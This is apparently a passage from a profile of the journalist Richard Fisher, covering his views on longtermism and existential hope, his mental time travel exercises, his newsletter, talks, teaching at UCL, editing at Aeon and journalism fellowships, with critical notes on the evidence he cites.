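Both went a bit too far. Curry attributes to effective altruists a belief that most of them would reject, and Fisher had reported their answer to it. The forum post attributes to Fisher a view he says he does not hold. The essay's subheading does give the post some support, since it promises "a longtermism that works for the people of tomorrow" and of today, though an editor may well have written that line. The essay's tone is also friendlier than a rebuke. Fisher disclosed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, had made two grants that supported the book, paid directly to his research assistant and his international publicist. There is no sign that the money changed what he wrote, but the grants are relevant to readers who take the essay as an attack on the movement.

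### Extinction and hope

Fisher commissioned several researchers who study catastrophe for Deep Civilisation, but their forecasts are not his. The 1 in 6 chance of human extinction by the end of the century, which he mentions in his Intergenerational Foundation article, is not his estimate either. It is one of four typical news items about the year 2100 that he lists to complain that such stories are rarely cheerful. The others are about drowned cities, the loss of nearly half the planet's species, and automation that leaves humans jobless.

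He gives no source for the 1 in 6 figure. It almost certainly comes from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. Ord also counts disasters that leave survivors with no hope of recovery, so "extinction" is not quite the right word. The figure is one philosopher's considered guess, and by far the largest part of it is the 1 in 10 chance he gives to a catastrophe from AI that does not share human values.

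In an excerpt from *The Long View* on Big Think, Fisher writes that when he talks about the deep future, people sometimes tell him that "we'll all be gone". He thinks too much of this pessimism turns into "doomism", which leaves people apathetic or angry and stuck in the present. He would rather believe that he can do something. He also says that most of the scholars he has met who study the end of the world are not doomists. That is not very reassuring, since people who think nothing can be done are unlikely to make a career of studying the problem.

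He prefers "existential hope", a term some long-term thinkers use for the possibility of radical turns for the better. He calls the society he hopes for a "deep civilization", in which businesses have ethical aims, politicians look beyond their own voters and journalists provide context instead of outrage. He quotes Ord, who writes that a world without agony and injustice is only a lower bound on how good life could be.

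The excerpt ends with two paths, one where humanity destroys itself because it failed to think long term and one where it flourishes for millions of years. Here Fisher sounds much more like a longtermist than he does in Vox. But survival takes more than foresight, because people who think carefully about the next thousand years can still have a laboratory accident or misread a radar screen. In the excerpt, Fisher doesn't give odds for either path, say which dangers worry him most, or mention AI.

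### AI

Fisher has no known public statement on AI risk, AI regulation or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), including in 2025 and 2026. He may have expressed a view in his BBC articles, but his opinions about short-termism are not enough to infer one.

Fisher's website lists an explainer he wrote for the BBC, "The A-Z of AI: 30 terms you need to understand artificial intelligence". The UK Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) glossary and prompt library* links to it as one of eleven outside glossaries. The article is a useful reference, but defining a term doesn't commit Fisher to any of the arguments in which people use it.

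In November 2025 Fisher also shared *Holes in the web*, an essay by Deepak Varuvel Dennison in Aeon, where Fisher works. Dennison argues that huge areas of human knowledge are missing from the internet, and therefore from generative AI. It is unclear whether Fisher helped edit the essay, and editors often share their magazine's work, so the post is weak evidence of his own views on AI.

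## What has he done as a freelance writer, speaker, teacher and Aeon editor?

Fisher started his newsletter, The Long View: A Field Guide, in about 2020, around the end of his year at MIT. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists it as monthly but counts only 27 issues before it stopped appearing in 2024, or one every seven or eight weeks. It was free and had more than 2,000 subscribers, according to Sidestack, another directory.

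The last issue was about why books take so long to come out, probably because the paperback of *The Long View* was published in March 2024. It discussed Tauchnitz, a German publisher that dropped hard covers in the mid-1800s when it reprinted British and American authors for readers in continental Europe. In earlier issues, Fisher asked readers to nominate a mascot for long-term thinking (suggestions ranged from trees to tardigrades) and then the best places to encounter deep time. He also visited the Time Pyramid in Wemding, a small German town where the citizens add one block every ten years and expect to finish in 3183. In the same issue, he fact-checked the pop song "Year 3000".

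Most of this is lighter than the book, though the issue on the dangers of long-term thinking was an exception. The newsletter's page recommends Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism and existential risk, so Fisher was happy to send his readers to people he partly disagrees with. His author line there still lists the BBC as his employer, so he seems not to have updated the page since he changed jobs.

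### A guide to mental time travel

Fisher says on his website that he freelances for the New York Times, The Observer, MIT Technology Review, Vox and New Scientist, as well as the BBC. Of the 19 entries in the site's main list of his writing, 17 are from the BBC. His most practical freelance piece, *How to do mental time travel*, turns the hopeful half of his book into exercises. He wrote it, apparently in 2024, for Psyche, Aeon's sister magazine.

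The first exercise is a questionnaire in which readers rate how well fifteen statements describe them. The answers show which of five outlooks on time they lean towards. Philip Zimbardo, the psychologist who ran the Stanford prison experiment, developed the full test with John Boyd. People with a "past-negative" outlook dwell on old pain, and those with a "present-fatalistic" outlook think nothing they do matters. Zimbardo and Boyd recommend low scores on these two outlooks, and moderate to high scores for nostalgia, enjoyment of the moment and planning ahead.

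This is an odd place to start, because the three statements that measure a "future" outlook are about setting goals, meeting tomorrow's deadlines and finishing projects on time. A manager who always meets quarterly targets would agree with all three, but Fisher thinks quarterly targets are one cause of short-termism.

Next he asks readers to imagine a conversation with their future self. The psychologist Hal Hershfield argues that people think of their future selves almost as strangers, and in one of his studies people put more money aside for retirement after seeing their own faces edited to look older. Fisher asked him to turn his findings into an exercise, and Hershfield wrote eight open questions, such as what the older self regrets and what it would worry about less. The questions are free to try, but Fisher cites no test of them, and imagining a conversation is quite different from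 looking at an aged photograph. Fisher also keeps a diary of events decades away, including his retirement in 2046, and says it makes him more inclined to exercise and eat well.

The guide then moves from the reader's own future to other people's. In one experiment, researchers gave one group data about the effects of climate change around the world. A second group got the same data and a story about a woman in 2105 who was sunburnt and had an itchy rash from swimming in a polluted sea. The second group was more likely to pick up environmental brochures on the way out. Fisher concludes that one person's perspective seemed to cause more concern than "a barrage of statistics". But because both groups had the statistics, the experiment suggests that adding a story helps and can't show that a story works better than numbers. It also measured only a very small sacrifice, taking a brochure.

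Fisher borrows a more cheerful version of the exercise from the Long Time Project, founded by Ella Saltmarshe and Beatrice Pembroke, who both also wrote for Deep Civilisation. Readers picture a child they know turning 90 and raising a toast to thank them, then decide what the thanks are for.

The exercises for deep time rely on what Fisher calls "temporal windows", ordinary places where a person can notice a much longer timescale. His own examples in London are the burial mounds in Richmond Park, which are more than 4,000 years old and which he had often walked past without noticing, and roadworks that expose layers of tarmac and rock. David Farrier, the literature academic who went to Siccar Point with him, once stood among Shanghai's skyscrapers and imagined which materials would survive for millions of years. Fisher says such thoughts give him a feeling of awe, and that psychologists have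 found awe makes people ruminate less and behave more generously. But people also feel awe at mountains, so the benefit may have little to do with thinking about time.

He also suggests counting in generations instead of years, which makes the past seem much closer. Someone born in the 1980s is about seven generations from Charles Dickens and 17 from Shakespeare. The places on a family tree double with each generation, so a person has 2<sup>17</sup>, or about 131,000, of them 17 generations back. Fisher acknowledges that the real number of people is smaller, because cousins marry and the same ancestor then fills several places. He points out that one of those ancestors could have seen an original performance of *Hamlet*, if the family is British. He expects almost 11 billion more births before 2100.

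Another exercise is "future-gifting", a habit that James Janson Young, who runs a YouTube channel about long-term thinking, took up while recovering from surgery. It can be as simple as writing a letter to open in 2030. Young argues that being generous to one's future self makes it easier to be generous to other people in the future. Fisher offers no study to support this, the most important step in the argument. Much of the evidence in *The Long View* also fails to connect prudence with concern for strangers.

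Fisher ends the exercises by telling readers to find a community. The Long Now Foundation's London volunteers meet monthly in a pub and go to Oxfordshire once a year to help maintain the White Horse of Uffington. He also suggests looking into effective altruists, notes that they have attracted controversy, and refers readers to MacAskill's book to judge for themselves.

A postscript about work contains the best story in the guide. In *Moral Mazes* (1988) the sociologist Robert Jackall described managers who "milk" a factory. They arrive, drive the workers and machines hard enough to hit the board's targets, and win a promotion before anything breaks. The next manager inherits unhappy staff and worn-out equipment. Jackall's managers may have understood perfectly well what they were doing, so an imagined conversation with their future selves would probably have told them to carry on. Fisher's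 own advice is to keep a long-term mission separate from daily tactics and yearly strategy. (He also writes that quarterly reports come out every four months. They come out every three.)

*Mental Time Travel Exercises*, an item in the recommendations newsletter Recomendo, shared several of the exercises with readers. Most take a few minutes and need no equipment, so they are easy to share. It is less clear whether they change behaviour for long, and Fisher mostly relies on his own experience for evidence of this.

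### Talks and a weekend in a Welsh castle

Fisher has spoken at events from Chile to Australia, and most of his documented talks present *The Long View*. On 3 May 2024 he spoke with Jo Durrant for an hour at the Guernsey Literary Festival. According to the event listing, they would discuss how cultural pressures and psychological habits shorten people's sense of time, and how a longer view can offer "guidance, meaning and hope".

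Two weeks earlier he had joined a 90-minute online conversation with the anthropologist Vincent Ialenti, who had studied the experts planning Finland's nuclear waste repository. Long Now Boston, which organised the event, reports in *Time-Blinkered* that Fisher said attracting attention had become ever more important in journalism during his career, while credibility and accuracy had come to matter less. He knew the pressure first-hand from years at a site that carried advertising, but this is one editor's impression. The account also expresses the hope that people will learn to resist these technologies because they are still new.

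The host asked how thinking about deep time helps people face death. The answer was that people who feel more connected to the past and future worry less about dying, though the account does not say which speaker gave it. Fisher is less reassuring in the Psyche guide, where he admits that filling in a diary decades ahead is a little morbid because it shows how little time is left.

He discussed politics more on the FUTURES Podcast, recorded in September 2023, than in the Psyche guide, which covers habits at length and hardly mentions governments. The podcast lists about twelve minutes on policy and nearly nine on religion, but only 23 seconds under the heading of new psychological habits.

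In autumn 2024, Fisher hosted the first deep-time tour run by New Scientist's travel business, a weekend at Craig-y-nos, a Victorian castle in the Brecon Beacons. *What a science tour of Wales taught me about time, the earth*, by Damien Gabet for the London newspaper City AM, describes Fisher's opening talk. He began with the ages of the universe and the Earth, then asked where people's concept of time comes from, tracing it from the cycles of farming to the factory clocks of the Industrial Revolution. Lauren Holt, another of the Deep Civilisation writers, gave a talk on how complex systems evolve and break down.

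The guests also visited caves, looked at Saturn through a telescope and walked 4.6 kilometres across the hills while a guide narrated the Earth's 4.6-billion-year history, with each metre standing for a million years. New Scientist's *The science of deep time*, a programme for the tour, compares human history on this scale to the length of a finger. That is not quite right, because the roughly 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* would take up some 30 centimetres, and written history about 5 millimetres.

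Gabet loved the weekend, but he went at the organisers' invitation, while paying guests would have spent £850 or more. A second tour was due to run from 1 to 3 September 2025, according to the events listing Accrue. In New Scientist's programme, Fisher finishes with a talk on longtermism and on what archaeologists will find of us in 100,000 years. His website says he has hosted "tours" for New Scientist but describes only a three-day trip to Wales, so it is unclear whether he also hosted the second tour.

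Fisher also works as a consultant. He says he has contributed to projects "ranging from museum exhibitions to an archive on the Moon", but he does not name them or explain what he did.

### Teaching at UCL and the move to Aeon

Fisher teaches digital skills and co-teaches science journalism on University College London's master's course in science communication. He was an honorary research associate at the university in spring 2024, according to his Long Now Boston biography, and is now an honorary professor of practice in its department of science and technology studies. The science journalist Helen Pearson, who also teaches on the course, holds the same title, according to the department. The title therefore seems to recognise experience in journalism and does not imply an academic research career.

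He became an honorary professor before he left the BBC, since Psyche describes him as both an honorary professor and a BBC senior journalist. He probably moved to Aeon after May 2024, when festivals were still introducing him as a BBC journalist. He had moved by 12 May 2025, when he wrote a Bluesky post congratulating "my colleagues" at Psyche on their relaunch.

Aeon publishes free long essays and videos on ideas and culture. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2025) published a notice saying that Fisher was looking for mathematicians to write for it. The magazine has about a million readers a month and pays £600 for an essay. Each author works with an editor, a fact-checker and an art editor. Aeon is particularly interested in academics at the start of their careers, and this suits Fisher, who told MIT that he liked helping people write the piece that made their name. But £600 is not much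 for a long essay, and someone with a university salary can accept it more easily than a freelance journalist can.

In his Aeon profile, Fisher says he commissions mainly on the physical sciences, such as geology, cosmology, oceans, climate and mathematics. He also wants essays that use psychology, philosophy or history to examine people's relationship with technology. Most of his writers are academics, other experts or authors of books.

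The twelve essays on the profile are more varied than that. Only four are clearly about the physical sciences, covering volcanic eruptions, how early life began, the largest structures in the universe and the ocean's cycles. Others cover slime moulds that can remember, a forgotten French genre of science fiction, and how people have used the word "monster" to deny others their humanity. None is about mathematics, which may be why he was advertising for mathematicians.

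Some of the essays he has edited reflect his older interests. Luke Kemp, who wrote about the collapse of civilisations for Deep Civilisation, argues that collapse often had upsides for ordinary people. Farrier asks whether humans should edit the genes of wild species to save them. Fisher also edited "Holes in the web", the essay on missing knowledge and generative AI that he promoted in November 2025.

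### Two fellowships

In February 2022, Ohio University named Fisher one of 22 fellows in its Kiplinger programme, a week of training for working journalists (Ohio University, 2022). The programme had taught digital media for twelve years and was switching to climate change, which its director thought newsrooms were underreporting. The workshops covered climate science, natural disasters, environmental justice and finding local angles on global stories. The fellows would also spend a day learning to report using only a smartphone.

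Fisher may not have taken part in this fellowship. By April, Ohio University was expecting only 19 fellows, and Fisher's website says he "was selected" for it but "participated" in a later one.

The later one was the Logan fellowship at the Marine Biological Laboratory, a research centre in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 14 to 24 May 2026. It lets journalists do research themselves, away from deadlines, so that they understand how scientists work. The laboratory's *Logan Science Journalism Program* says that the laboratory pays for travel, food and lodging, and that fellows choose between a biomedical and an environmental course. Fisher was one of six journalists on the environmental course, according to the laboratory. He had left geology for journalism 24 years earlier.
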